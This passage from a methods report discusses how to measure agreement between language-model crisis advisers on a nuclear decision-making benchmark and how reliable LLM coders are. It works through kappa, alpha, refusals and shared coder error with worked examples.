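| Percent agreement | pₒ = matching scenarios / all scenarios | How often two advisers get the same code |
| Cohen's kappa | κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) | How far they match beyond what their category frequencies would produce |
| Krippendorff's alpha | α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ | The same for any number of advisers, with an adjustable penalty for each kind of mismatch |
| Correlation | r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²] | Whether two advisers' numbers rise and fall together across scenarios |
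| Jensen-Shannon distance | √[½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)] | How different two distributions of codes are |

In the formula for kappa, pₑ is the share of matches expected by chance. To find it, the researcher multiplies the two advisers' frequencies for each category and adds up the products.

Alpha depends on the distances between codes. Dₒ is the average squared distance between the codes that different advisers received for the same scenario, and Dₑ is the average between any two codes in the data. The researcher chooses how to measure distance. For options with no order, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For numbers, it is the difference between them. For rungs on a ladder, the researcher needs to know only their order. The squared distance between rungs c and k is [n_c + … + n_k − (n_c + n_k)/2]², where each n is the number of codes on a rung, so two rungs are far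 apart if many codes fall between them.

Krippendorff's alpha depends on how the distance between codes is defined. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, calculated alpha for one set of codes from four observers. It was 0.743 when he treated the codes as names, 0.815 as ranks and 0.849 as evenly spaced numbers.

Correlation suits probabilities of war, but it ignores their level. If one adviser's probability is always 20 points higher than another's, r is 1 although the two never give the same number. Correlating forecast errors can also overstate agreement. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. An error there is the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), and every model faces the same outcome. If half the events happen, and two advisers' forecasts have a standard deviation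 of 20 points but no relation to each other or to the events, their errors will still have a correlation of about 0.86. A study of agreement should therefore correlate the forecasts themselves.

In the Jensen-Shannon distance, P and Q are the two advisers' distributions over the categories, and M is their average. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and √ln 2, or about 0.83, when they have no category in common.

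### Two pairs of advisers

Suppose Advisers F and G write memos on the same 100 crises, and a coder records whether each memo recommends a nuclear option, meaning a nuclear threat or nuclear use. F recommends a nuclear option in two crises, and G recommends one in a different crisis. Advisers H and J each recommend a nuclear option in 20 crises, but never in the same crisis.

| | F and G | H and J |
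|---|---|---|
| Neither recommends a nuclear option | 97 | 60 |
| Only the first adviser does | 2 | 20 |
| Only the second adviser does | 1 | 20 |
| Both do | 0 | 0 |
| Percent agreement | 97% | 60% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.01 | −0.25 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.01 | −0.24 |
| Correlation | −0.01 | −0.25 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.03 | 0 |

For F and G, pₑ is 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.9704. That is slightly more than the observed 0.97, so kappa is −0.0004 / 0.0296, or about −0.01. For H and J, pₑ is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa is (0.60 − 0.68) / 0.32 = −0.25.

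The low kappa for F and G is easy to misread as disagreement. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, shows that kappa with two categories is a rescaled covariance. Kappa therefore measures whether the advisers single out the same crises, and F and G recommend nuclear use in only three crises between them. If G's one nuclear recommendation had been in one of F's two crises, kappa would be 0.66, indicating fairly strong agreement instead of none beyond chance.

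For H and J, the Jensen-Shannon distance is the misleading statistic. It is 0, as it would be for two copies of the same adviser, yet whenever one made a nuclear recommendation, the other opposed it.

"Chance-corrected agreement" can also refer to different kinds of chance. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) assumes that an uninformed model picks evenly among the options. On that assumption, F and G would match by luck half the time and score (0.97 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.94. This is a weak baseline for a model that strongly prefers one option. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) reports a consistency of 0.87 for a system that ignores the question, and subtracts whatever consistency a model's general preference for an option would produce. Kappa makes much the same correction but becomes unstable when nearly every answer is the same.

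### Rare answers in the nuclear benchmark

NDM Bench contains a real case like F and G. DeepSeek's alpha was 0.00 on whether states should seek nuclear weapons, although its runs matched on almost every prompt. Jensen and colleagues calculated alpha by treating each of a model's five runs as a separate coder.

DeepSeek recommended seeking the weapons in 0.07% of its answers, or about three out of 4,265. If those three came from different prompts, each was the only such answer in its prompt's five runs, and alpha is about −0.0005. This fits the researchers' remark that DeepSeek's value was slightly negative.

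Claude, ERNIE and Gemini never recommended seeking nuclear weapons, and the benchmark gives all three an alpha of 1.00. So a difference of about three answers can move alpha from its maximum to 0.00. Alpha is actually undefined for these three models, because Dₒ and Dₑ are both zero. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports kappa as 0 when both coders give every text the same code, while *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, leaves such statistics undefined. "Undefined, with 100% raw agreement" is the most informative entry, because a 1.00 or 0 alone could lead readers to opposite conclusions about identical data.

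Kappa also has a ceiling below 1 when two advisers use a category at very different rates. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) derives this limit for image classifiers. In the escalation scenarios, ERNIE chose nuclear options in 8.3% of its answers and GLM in 22.9%. If each model gave one answer per scenario at those rates, and GLM chose a nuclear option whenever ERNIE did, their kappa would be only about 0.47. A kappa of 0.4 would therefore be close to the maximum for these two models, but mediocre for two models with equal rates.

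### What the benchmark's distances leave out

To compare models, Jensen and colleagues worked out each model's distribution of answers within every scenario, averaged these distributions over all the scenarios, and measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between the averages. The distances therefore can't distinguish a pair like H and J from two advisers who choose nuclear options in the same crises.

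DeepSeek and GLM, for example, are the most similar pair in escalation. Their published answer shares are only about 0.04 apart, and they threatened nuclear force in 20% and 22% of responses. But these shares alone are consistent with any rate of matching answers from zero to about 95%. The true rate is probably well above zero, because both models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Anyone worried that two governments' advisers would make the same mistake in the same crisis still needs the rate of matching answers for individual scenarios. The responses are public, so researchers can calculate it without running the models again.

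Averages can hide individual errors in other fields too. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared models with real survey respondents and found that the models imitated a group's overall distribution of answers much better than its members' individual answers.

One remedy is to calculate the Jensen-Shannon distance within each scenario and average the results. But with five runs per model, this average will be too high, because two models with identical tendencies will often produce different sets of five answers. Counting matches between pairs of runs avoids that problem.

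### Wider and narrower categories

Jensen and colleagues grouped the five escalation options into three tiers: no escalation, conventional (threat or use) and nuclear (threat or use). Their escalation alphas, which range from 0.46 for DeepSeek to 0.78 for Gemini, use a distance of 0 within a tier and 1 between tiers, so a model that threatens a nuclear strike in one run and launches it in the next counts as perfectly consistent. All five runs gave the same answer on 43% of escalation prompts, and their answers fell in the same tier on 53%.

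The researchers chose tiers to avoid claiming that using conventional force is less escalatory than threatening nuclear force. That is a fair reason not to rank the two, but it doesn't require treating a nuclear threat and nuclear use as the same answer. The distance also ignores how far apart the tiers are. It counts a move from restraint to a nuclear option the same as a move from restraint to a conventional threat, although 11% of prompts produced both restraint and a nuclear option.

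Grouping responses into tiers raises agreement more for some models than for others. Llama's five runs were identical on 36% of prompts and Qwen's on 37%, but Llama's all fell in the same tier on 54% and Qwen's on only 47%. Llama often switched between threatening and using conventional force. Tier-level agreement misses this because both actions are in the same tier.

Merging categories never lowers percent agreement, but it can raise or lower kappa. Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, proved that almost any agreement table with three or more categories has one pair of categories whose merger raises kappa and another whose merger lowers it.

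| | Mother: type 1 | Mother: type 2 | Mother: type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father: type 1 | 44% | 5% | 1% |
| Father: type 2 | 7% | 20% | 3% |
| Father: type 3 | 9% | 5% | 6% |

The parents agree in 70% of cases, and kappa is 0.49.

| Types merged | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.49 |
| 1 and 2 | 82% | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 80% | 0.52 |
| 2 and 3 | 78% | 0.56 |

The merger with the most raw agreement has the lowest kappa, because it puts most children in a single category. Merging categories raises kappa when the parents mix them up unusually often, given how common they are. In a table of five occupational classes, successive mergers raised kappa from 0.18 to as high as 0.41 or lowered it to as low as −0.28.

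A researcher who tries several groupings after seeing the codes can therefore find one that makes the advisers look more alike. Researchers should choose the grouping based on their research question and record it in the codebook before coding starts. For example, merging threats with use is reasonable in a study of whether advisers ever cross the nuclear threshold, but not in a study of how they would use nuclear weapons.

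For the three ordered levels of intervention in the non-proliferation scenarios, the benchmark's appendix gives Krippendorff's formula for ranks, but with a minus sign in place of the plus in (n_c + n_k)/2. Applied to DeepSeek's answer frequencies, the printed formula would put "no intervention" further from "middle" than from "high". The minus sign is probably a misprint, but the published alphas should be recalculated to make sure.

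### Refusals and "none fits"

Suppose two advisers both give usable advice in 60 of 100 crises, and their advice matches in 30 of those. Both refuse to answer in another 30, and only one refuses in the remaining 10.

| Treatment of refusals | Agreement |
|---|---|
| An ordinary category, so two refusals match | 60% |
| Left out | 50% |
| Always a mismatch | 30% |

When two advisers both refuse, they behave alike but tell the president nothing about what to do, so it is best to report refusals separately and calculate agreement only on the crises where both gave usable advice. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) does something similar with questionnaires given in Chinese and English. It uses a separate yes-or-no variable for whether the model answered, and compares scores only where the model answered in both languages.

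Leaving refusals out can make the advisers look better than they are if they refuse mainly in the hardest crises, so readers need to know which crises are missing. Technical failures, such as a memo that breaks off halfway, should count as missing too. Jensen and colleagues included refusals and failures in their main distances, then repeated the calculation without them. The groupings of models changed only slightly, in arms control and non-proliferation.

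When two memos are both coded "none fits", someone has to compare the recommendations that the coder wrote down to see whether they match. If nobody can, the study should calculate agreement twice, counting all such pairs first as matches and then as mismatches, and publish both results.

### When a model disagrees with itself

If a model's advice changes from run to run, no other model can agree with it all the time. Suppose two models each recommend a threat of force in 80% of runs on the same crisis and talks in the other 20%. Two runs then match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, whether they come from the same model or from different ones.

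Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a formula that covers this case. For each scenario, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, add up the products, and then average over all scenarios:

S₁₂ = (1/N) Σₓ Σ꜀ p₁(c) · p₂(c)

Here N is the number of scenarios, x is a scenario and c is an option. For memos, p₁(c) is the share of the first adviser's runs that received code c. Using p₁ twice gives S₁₁, the first adviser's agreement with itself, and S₂₂ is the same for the second adviser. S₁₂ can't exceed √(S₁₁ · S₂₂), so dividing it by that limit gives a figure that reaches 1 when the advisers have identical tendencies in every scenario. If each adviser has five runs per scenario, each scenario provides 25 pairs of runs for S₁₂ but only ten each for S₁₁ and S₂₂, because a run shouldn't be compared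 with itself.

Reducing each adviser to its most common answer discards too much information. Goel and colleagues give the example of two nearly identical models whose top answers differ because one splits its probability 49–51 between two options and the other splits it 51–49.

The limit can be quite low. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had four small models choose between a true and a false answer to general questions. Errors had an average correlation of 0.40 between different models and 0.68 between runs of the same model. The different models look considerably more alike when 0.40 is compared with 0.68 instead of 1. For one model, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation between its own runs from 0.85 to 0.54, so two studies of the same models could report different agreement just because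 they used different temperatures.

In escalation, DeepSeek's five runs were identical on only 25% of prompts, compared with 72% for Gemini. Comparisons with DeepSeek will therefore tend to show less agreement, even when the other model has the same underlying tendencies. The raw and adjusted figures are both useful, because a government that asks each model once will see the raw agreement, while a researcher comparing the models' tendencies needs the adjusted figure. The coder's errors affect both figures and require a separate correction.

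### Is high agreement suspicious?

Kappa corrects for the agreement expected if each adviser assigned its recommendations to scenarios at random. But real crises differ in severity, and two sensible advisers with nothing else in common would both recommend more force in the worse ones. High kappa is therefore weak evidence that they share training data or methods.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show that models' apparent excess agreement depends on the comparison used to measure it. They reanalyzed exam answers from two large groups of models. When they allowed for some questions being harder than others, much of the excess disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they looked only at OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training,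 the excess almost vanished because the method treated the models' shared mistakes as evidence that the questions were hard. The excess reappeared as they added other companies' models.

Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently detailed baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. Researchers who claim that the advisers in a crisis study are too similar should therefore state their baseline and include advisers from several developers. The plain match rate may be enough for a government that only wants to know whether a second adviser would add anything new.

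### What to publish

For each pair of advisers, a study should publish the full cross-table of codes, the share of scenarios on which they match, and how often each adviser uses each category. Readers can then recalculate kappa, merge categories differently or see that a low value comes from three memos. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, kappa and raw agreement together because the chance-corrected figures can be low or unstable when one label dominates.

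The best statistics to add depend on the type of code.

| Code | Statistics to report with the cross-table or raw numbers |
|---|---|
| Recommended option | Percent agreement, kappa, agreement on each option |
| Rung on a ladder | Percent agreement, alpha with the distance for ranks |
| Probability of war | Correlation, average difference in percentage points and log-odds |

Warrens (2014) recommends reporting a separate figure for each category when there are three or more, and separate figures also help when there are two. A common measure is 2a / (2a + b), where a is the number of scenarios in which both advisers fall in the category and b is the number in which only one does. F and G have 98% agreement on avoiding nuclear options and 0% on recommending them, and these two figures together describe the pair better than either 97% or −0.01.

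Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole scenarios. The 853 proliferation prompts in NDM Bench come from only 25 scenarios, with different countries filled in, so treating them as 853 independent crises would make the results look far more certain than they are. Publishing the codes for each scenario would let readers see which crises the advisers disagree on, since a cross-table shows only how many there are.

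## How reliable is a language model as a coder?

Agreement statistics are calculated from the codes, so they can be misleading if the coder misread the memos. No published study appears to have tested model coders against several human experts on free-text crisis advice from language models. The nearest evidence comes from studies of social media comments about military crises, news reports of conflict, and texts from other political science research. It suggests that current models can match human coders on many tasks, but that their codes can change for reasons unrelated to the text.

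### Setting up a model coder

A model coder receives a prompt containing the codebook, the memo and instructions on how to answer. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, recommend describing every category in the same format, which both people and models can use. An entry for the fourth rung of the reef ladder might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | THREAT_OF_FORCE |
| Definition | The memo recommends warning another state that Orland will use military force under stated conditions |
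| Also counts | Private warnings to the other state's leaders |
| Doesn't count | Moving forces without a warning, which is a show of force |
| Example that fits | "Tell Veska that we will sink any ship that approaches the reef" |
| Example that doesn't fit | "Send two frigates to patrol near the reef" |

The prompt usually ends with an instruction to return only a label. Khare, Shin and Singhal (2026), in *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)*, used GPT-5.2 as a coder with a strict output format and a temperature of zero. In a crisis study, the coder should also quote the sentence it based the code on, so that people can check the code.

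Halterman and Keith give the model the whole codebook at once. A model given only one category at a time might code a drone strike as an assassination, because its prompt doesn't include the codebook's separate category for drone assassinations.

The researcher also has to decide whether to show the coder the scenario. Without it, the coder may lack the context to interpret "fetch the crew", but including it may lead the coder to code how dangerous the crisis is instead of what the memo recommends. A short, neutral summary of the facts is probably a good compromise, and coding a sample of memos with and without the summary would show how much it changes the results.

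Finally, the coder can read one memo at a time or compare two and pick the more escalatory one. Comparing pairs avoids having to define rungs, but it gives only a ranking, and comparing every pair in a set of 100 memos takes 4,950 comparisons.

### How closely do models match human coders?

Khare and colleagues had GPT-5.2 code Reddit comments about six India–Pakistan crises, including the 2025 fighting. The model recorded, for instance, whether a comment framed the conflict mainly as a security matter or a humanitarian one. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* had 13 models and three doctoral students code 100 texts for each of 14 political science tasks. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), a model and two people coded open-ended responses about policy risks for signs of prior familiarity or reinforcement.

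| Task | Texts | Agreement between people | Agreement between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame of a comment on India and Pakistan | 250 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Type of comment (opinion, question, satire, factual claim) | 250 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Seven political science tasks with higher human agreement | 100 each | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven political science tasks with lower human agreement | 100 each | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
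| Responses about policy risks | 100 | 0.80 | 0.66 and 0.71 |

The political science figures are Krippendorff's alpha and exclude the oldest model, Mistral 7B, which did worse. The other figures are Cohen's kappa. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) found a similar pattern in conversations about conflict resolution and project management. Expert raters agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.45 to 0.64, and a model agreed with them about as well.

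Models roughly match people in most of these results, but some of the human benchmarks are low. The doctoral students had no training or practice round, so a trained team would probably have agreed more. In the India–Pakistan study, the model's figures measure its agreement with the final codes, which people chose after settling their differences. On frame, sentiment and attitudes to the two countries, the model's kappa was 0.65 to 0.74 with a coder who relied on translations for Hindi and Urdu, but 0.54 to 0.60 with one who read both languages. Few comments needed translating, so Khare and colleagues suspect that the model and the first coder both lacked regional knowledge. A model coding crisis memos could similarly miss a phrase that a diplomat would recognize as a warning.

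On sentiment, GPT-5.2 seemed to do much better than the human coders, with a kappa of 0.72 compared with 0.55. But GPT-5.2 had also voted on the disputed comments when the final codes were settled, so its kappa partly measured agreement with its own votes. A crisis study should not let the model coder help settle the final codes.

A coder can also have good overall agreement but fail on rare categories. GPT-5.2 found only one of the 14 factual claims in the comment sample. Recommendations to use nuclear weapons may be equally rare in a set of crisis memos, and they are the most important ones to catch. A random sample may contain too few of them to test the coder, so the researcher should add more memos that contain them.

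Models don't always match human coders. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a model's scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.17 and 0.16 on two writing tasks, but at 0.58 on image generation. A model can also reach the right score for the wrong reasons. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 and 50 people rate conversations in which an AI system might misbehave. The model's scores correlated with the people's average at 0.84, but when both picked which kinds of bad behavior had occurred, their choices had an F1 of just 0.11. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a coder misses cases or raises false alarms. A crisis coder might likewise put a memo on the right rung because of the wrong sentence, and then misplace a memo in which the right and wrong sentences point to different rungs.

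### Following the codebook

Some disagreement comes from the codebook, whether people or models apply it. In one task from *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, students and models judged whether a text dealt with an adversary's domestic politics. Agreement among the students (alpha) was 0.27. After the researchers added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, it rose to 0.64, and several models agreed with the students almost as well as the students agreed with each other. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

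Researchers can more easily overlook a vague category when the coder is a model. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith 2025) compares four codebooks that define "protest" differently. A report that "a group of angry youth smashed the windows of businesses" is a protest in some of them but not in others. Human coders tend to ask about such cases, which forces the researcher to decide, whereas a model returns a plausible label. In the paper's simulations, a more accurate model didn't remove the bias from an incomplete definition. A crisis researcher who asks a model only whether a memo "recommends escalation" has the same problem, since the question leaves the definition to the model.

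Even when given a full definition, a model may rely on the label's ordinary meaning. In *Codebook LLMs*, Mistral-7B labeled an event a "rally" when the word appeared in the text, although the event met the codebook's definition of a demonstration. Halterman and Keith also tested whether two models would follow an arbitrary exception. They added a rule that a category didn't apply if the document discussed an elephant, and inserted a sentence about elephants into some documents. Both models did poorly. Similarly, if a coding scheme for crisis memos counts only public threats, a model may still code a private ultimatum as a threat because most people would call it one.

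*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* tested four small models on news reports of political events. Its codebook distinguishes announcing a hunger strike (a threat) from carrying it out (a protest) and ending it (a concession). Given only the names of 15 categories, the models averaged an F1 of 0.46. Adding definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases raised the average to 0.63. When the researchers merged the categories into cooperation and conflict, F1 was 0.91. The 14 tasks with the doctoral students were also all yes-or-no questions, so parity on those tasks doesn't guarantee parity on a scale with many levels.

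The researchers then reversed the order of the categories in the fuller codebook, which changed 21% of the codes but barely changed accuracy (62% before, 63% after). Stable accuracy is not enough for a study of agreement between advisers, because agreement depends on individual codes. If each memo independently has a 21% chance of getting a new code, a comparison of two advisers will have at least one changed code in 38% of scenarios.

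All the models in these two studies had 12 billion parameters or fewer, and today's best models may well follow codebooks better. Researchers can easily check this by asking the model to classify the codebook's own examples, reversing the order of the categories, or replacing a label such as "threat of force" with "category 4". The first two tests don't require human codes.

### When a different coder changes the conclusion

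Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often a model's coding errors lead to a wrong research finding. They repeated 37 coding tasks from 21 published studies, using 18 models and a range of prompts. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the results from the models' codes with those from human codes.

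The strongest models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and small models for about half. Most of these errors missed a real difference. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humor to over 65% for classifying ideology or framing with some setups. Crisis advice is probably closer to ideology than to humor. When a result was close to the threshold for statistical significance, the error rate approached 70%. A study comparing two advisers who differ only slightly in how much force they recommend would often produce results close to that threshold.

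A researcher who wanted a particular answer could usually get it by choosing among the models and a handful of prompts. Baumann and colleagues could produce a false finding this way for 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect, and reverse the direction of 68% of the real effects. Differences in prompt design explained less than 1% of the variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion that their analysis accounted for, so no style of prompt was reliably safer, even though switching prompts could change an individual result. Crisis researchers should therefore choose the model and prompt before seeing any results, and report every combination they tried.

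The 31% figure is dated, because the strongest models in the study are now well behind the best available. Baumann and colleagues also treated the human codes as correct, so some of the "wrong" conclusions may reflect human mistakes.

Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, tested newer models on something closer to a crisis simulation. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro acted as umpires for 378 actions from nine wargames about an AI security incident. They set each action's difficulty, and a fixed die roll decided whether it succeeded. A second run changed 3% to 6% of outcomes when the umpire started from a difficulty in the rulebook and adjusted it, and 14% to 16% when it set the difficulty freely. Replacing one model with the other changed more outcomes than a rerun did, by about 3 percentage points, though nine games are too few to be sure of that difference.

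Epstein measured only how stable the rulings were, not whether they were right. The results still support the two-step coding recommended for escalation ladders, because looking up the rung limits the coder's freedom, much as the rulebook limited the umpires' freedom.

Totals can hide disagreements here too. A panel of four models reached a different outcome from the rulebook on 40 of the 378 actions, but counted only eight more successes overall. Two coders could likewise report the same overall profile for an adviser while disagreeing about individual crises.

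### Order, scale and length

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five models score the quality of answers from 1 to 5. When they changed the scoring instructions but not the answers, even GPT-4o, one of the more stable models, changed many of its scores.

| Change to the instructions | Scores that changed |
|---|---|
| List the levels from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5 | 20–24% |
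| Use letters instead of numbers | 18–20% |
| Use Roman numerals | 16–23% |
| Add a sample answer with a score of 5 | 46% |

The last figure is partly reasonable, because a sample answer gives the model new information and may improve its scores. The other changes shifted scores by less than 0.3 points on average, so most of the scores that changed probably moved by one point. On the reef ladder, however, one point separates a show of force from a threat. Numbering the rungs or listing them from war down to concession could therefore change some codes. A sample memo coded as a threat might also shift the codes of similar memos toward that rung. Using named rungs, and coding a sample with the ladder in both orders, would reveal much of this.

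The order in which a model sees two texts can also change which one it picks. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, asked 13 models which of two answers was better, then swapped the answers and asked again. On difficult pairs, even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts nearly a quarter of the time. If a coder always saw Adviser A's memo first, a preference for the first position could make A look more escalatory throughout the study. The researcher should show the coder each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdict changes.

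The effect of length is harder to assess. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists length among seven superficial features that can shift a model's scores. Another is a note about the source, such as "GPT-4" or "GPT-2", which is a good reason to remove advisers' names before coding. But this research concerns quality scores, so it doesn't show whether a model would rate a longer crisis memo as more or less escalatory.

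A language model coder may rate an assessment as more or less aggressive than its actual recommendation. Suppose Adviser K discusses five options, including a missile strike on Veska's port, but rejects four of them and recommends arbitration. A coder looking for the most escalatory action mentioned may record the strike. Adviser L recommends the strike in one sentence, then spends three paragraphs on consulting allies and caring for the wounded. A coder going by its overall impression may rate L as cautious. If one adviser model habitually writes like K, the coder could repeat the same error across scenarios, making it look like a real difference between advisers.

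Researchers can test for this by adding rejected options or harmless detail to short memos and checking whether the codes stay the same. Asking the coder to quote the sentence containing the recommendation should also help, because a quotation from a rejected option is easy to spot.

### Should a model do the coding?

There is a strong practical case for using models as coders. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith imagine a project that relies entirely on people and takes two years, including a year to get funding. A project that combines a model with hand-coded examples needs two weeks to write the definitions, a day of hand-coding and $10 for the model. The figures are illustrative, but the difference in scale is realistic. Khare and colleagues coded 305,217 comments, far more than a small team could read. A crisis researcher could use a model to code every run from every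 adviser, then recode them all under a second codebook.

Cheap human coding isn't necessarily better. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, 165 online workers agreed with the doctoral students much less than recent models did. When Feng and colleagues gave their comparison test to human judges, about a third of the verdicts on complex tasks were also inconsistent.

The main objection is that a model's code can match the human codes and still be wrong. The same is true of a human coder's, and people often disagree about escalation. In *DeEscalWild* (2026), people rated dialogues for de-escalation training on 15 criteria. Their agreement (weighted kappa) averaged 0.73 and was lowest, at 0.58, on how the dialogue escalated or calmed down. Those were conversations between individuals. Experts on international crises also disagree about other questions, such as whether a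 nuclear threat can be worse than a limited nuclear strike.

When the doctoral students disagreed about a text, the models were also more likely to disagree with them and with each other. On the seven tasks with higher human agreement, the models' agreement with one student averaged 0.89 when the other two students agreed and 0.66 when they didn't. The researchers conclude that a mismatch with a human code shouldn't automatically count as the model's error. That is fair for ambiguous texts, but missing an explicit order to attack is still an error.

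Several experts should code the same crisis memos separately, and the researcher should keep all their codes. If a naval officer and a diplomat disagree about whether a private ultimatum is a threat, a single official answer would hide the dispute and make one of them look wrong. A model that agrees with each expert about as well as they agree with each other is a reasonable choice for coding the remaining memos. It may still misread several advisers in the same way, even if its average agreement with the experts is high.

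## Can a model coder create agreement that the texts do not contain?

Suppose Advisers M and N write memos on the same 100 crises. In 60 of them, both memos name a clear course of action, and the two match in 30 of those. In the other 40, both advisers write something like "respond firmly but avoid needless provocation". The model coder has to pick an option, so it picks the one that seems to suit the crisis and gives both memos the same code. The study reports 70% agreement. If the advisers had been more specific and had matched half the time in those 40 crises too, the figure would have been 50%.

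The extra 20 points come from a shared coder error, in which the coder misreads several advisers' texts on the same scenario in the same way. An independent coder error, such as skipping over a "not" in M's memo, affects one text and is unrelated to how the coder misreads the others. Shared errors make advisers look more alike, while independent errors usually make them look less alike, so the coder's error rate alone doesn't show whether the agreement figure is too high or too low.

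### How coder errors change a correlation

Suppose the codes are numbers, such as probabilities of war. Each code is then the sum of three parts:

code = adviser's true position + shared error + independent error

The true position is the number that a correct reading would give. On any one scenario, M's code and N's code contain the same shared error but different independent errors. Let σ_T² be the variance of each adviser's true positions across scenarios, ρ the correlation between the two advisers' positions, and σ_S² and σ_E² the variances of the shared and independent errors. If the errors are unrelated to the positions and to each other, the measured correlation is

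r = (ρσ_T² + σ_S²) / (σ_T² + σ_S² + σ_E²)

The shared error is in both the numerator and the denominator because it moves both codes in the same direction, while the independent error only adds noise and so is only in the denominator. The table uses a true variance of 1 and a true correlation of 0.30.

| Coder error | Calculation | Measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 / 1 | 0.30 |
| Independent, variance 0.5 | 0.30 / 1.5 | 0.20 |
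| Shared, variance 0.5 | 0.80 / 1.5 | 0.53 |
| Both, variance 0.5 each | 0.80 / 2 | 0.40 |

With the same shared error, two advisers whose positions were uncorrelated would appear to correlate at 0.33. The last row also implies that averaging the coder's codes over several runs can move the measured correlation further from the true value. Averaging removes errors that change from run to run. If those make up all of the independent error, the measured correlation rises from 0.40 to 0.53.

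A shorter version of the formula covers all these cases. Let v be the coder's total error variance divided by the true variance, and k the correlation between its errors on M's texts and its errors on N's. Then

r = (ρ + kv) / (1 + v)

This is a weighted average of ρ and k, so the coder exaggerates agreement whenever its errors are more correlated than the advisers' positions are.

Using a different model to code each adviser helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Suppose each model's errors have a variance of 0.5, and the two sets of errors correlate at 0.6. The measured correlation is (0.30 + 0.6 × 0.5) / 1.5 = 0.40, the same as in the last row of the table.

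Errors can also move in opposite directions. A coder might expect an American and a Chinese model to disagree about the most dangerous crises, and so read vague passages as more forceful in one memo and less forceful in the other. If k were −0.6 and v were 0.5, the measured correlation would be zero even though the advisers actually agreed.

An error variance (v) of 0.5 is plausible. If two coders each had that much error and their errors were unrelated, their codes would correlate at 1 / 1.5 = 0.67. GPT-5.2 and the human coders agreed about that well on how Reddit comments framed the India–Pakistan crises (a kappa of 0.69), although kappa and correlation aren't interchangeable. Nobody knows how much of a coder's error on crisis memos is shared, so with v at 0.5 the measured correlation could be anywhere from 0.20 (k = 0) to 0.53 (k = 1).

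A constant offset is less of a problem. If a coder adds 10 points to every probability of war, the average is wrong but the correlation doesn't change. Ladders are an exception because they have a top rung. On a five-rung ladder, a coder that places every memo one rung too high will put memos from rungs 4 and 5 together on rung 5, so memos that disagree will be counted as agreeing.

### How a coder fills gaps

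Vague advice is probably the main source of shared error, because the coder has to supply the missing detail. The models tested by Belem and colleagues did something similar. They inferred a lower probability from a speaker's words when their own knowledge indicated that the statement was false, especially when the speaker used the vague word "possible".

Gap-filling breaks one of the assumptions behind the formula, since a coder that moves a code toward its own view also weakens the influence of the adviser's position. Suppose the coder's view of each scenario has weight w in every code and the adviser's position has weight 1 − w. If the coder's view varies as much as the advisers' positions do, and correlates with each of them at c, then

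r = [(1 − w)²ρ + w² + 2w(1 − w)c] / [(1 − w)² + w² + 2w(1 − w)c]

If the true correlation between two advisers' judgments is 0.30 and the coder's own view has a weight of one quarter in each coded judgment, the measured correlation is 0.37 when the coder's view is unrelated to the advisers' views. It rises to 0.47 when the coder's view correlates with each adviser's at 0.30. The second case seems more realistic when the coder and the advisers are all language models trained on much of the same text.

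A coder can also make shared errors on clear memos if it misapplies the codebook. For example, if the codebook counts only public threats but the coder also counts private ones, then in crises where a private ultimatum is a natural response, it will assign too high a code to every adviser who recommends one.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

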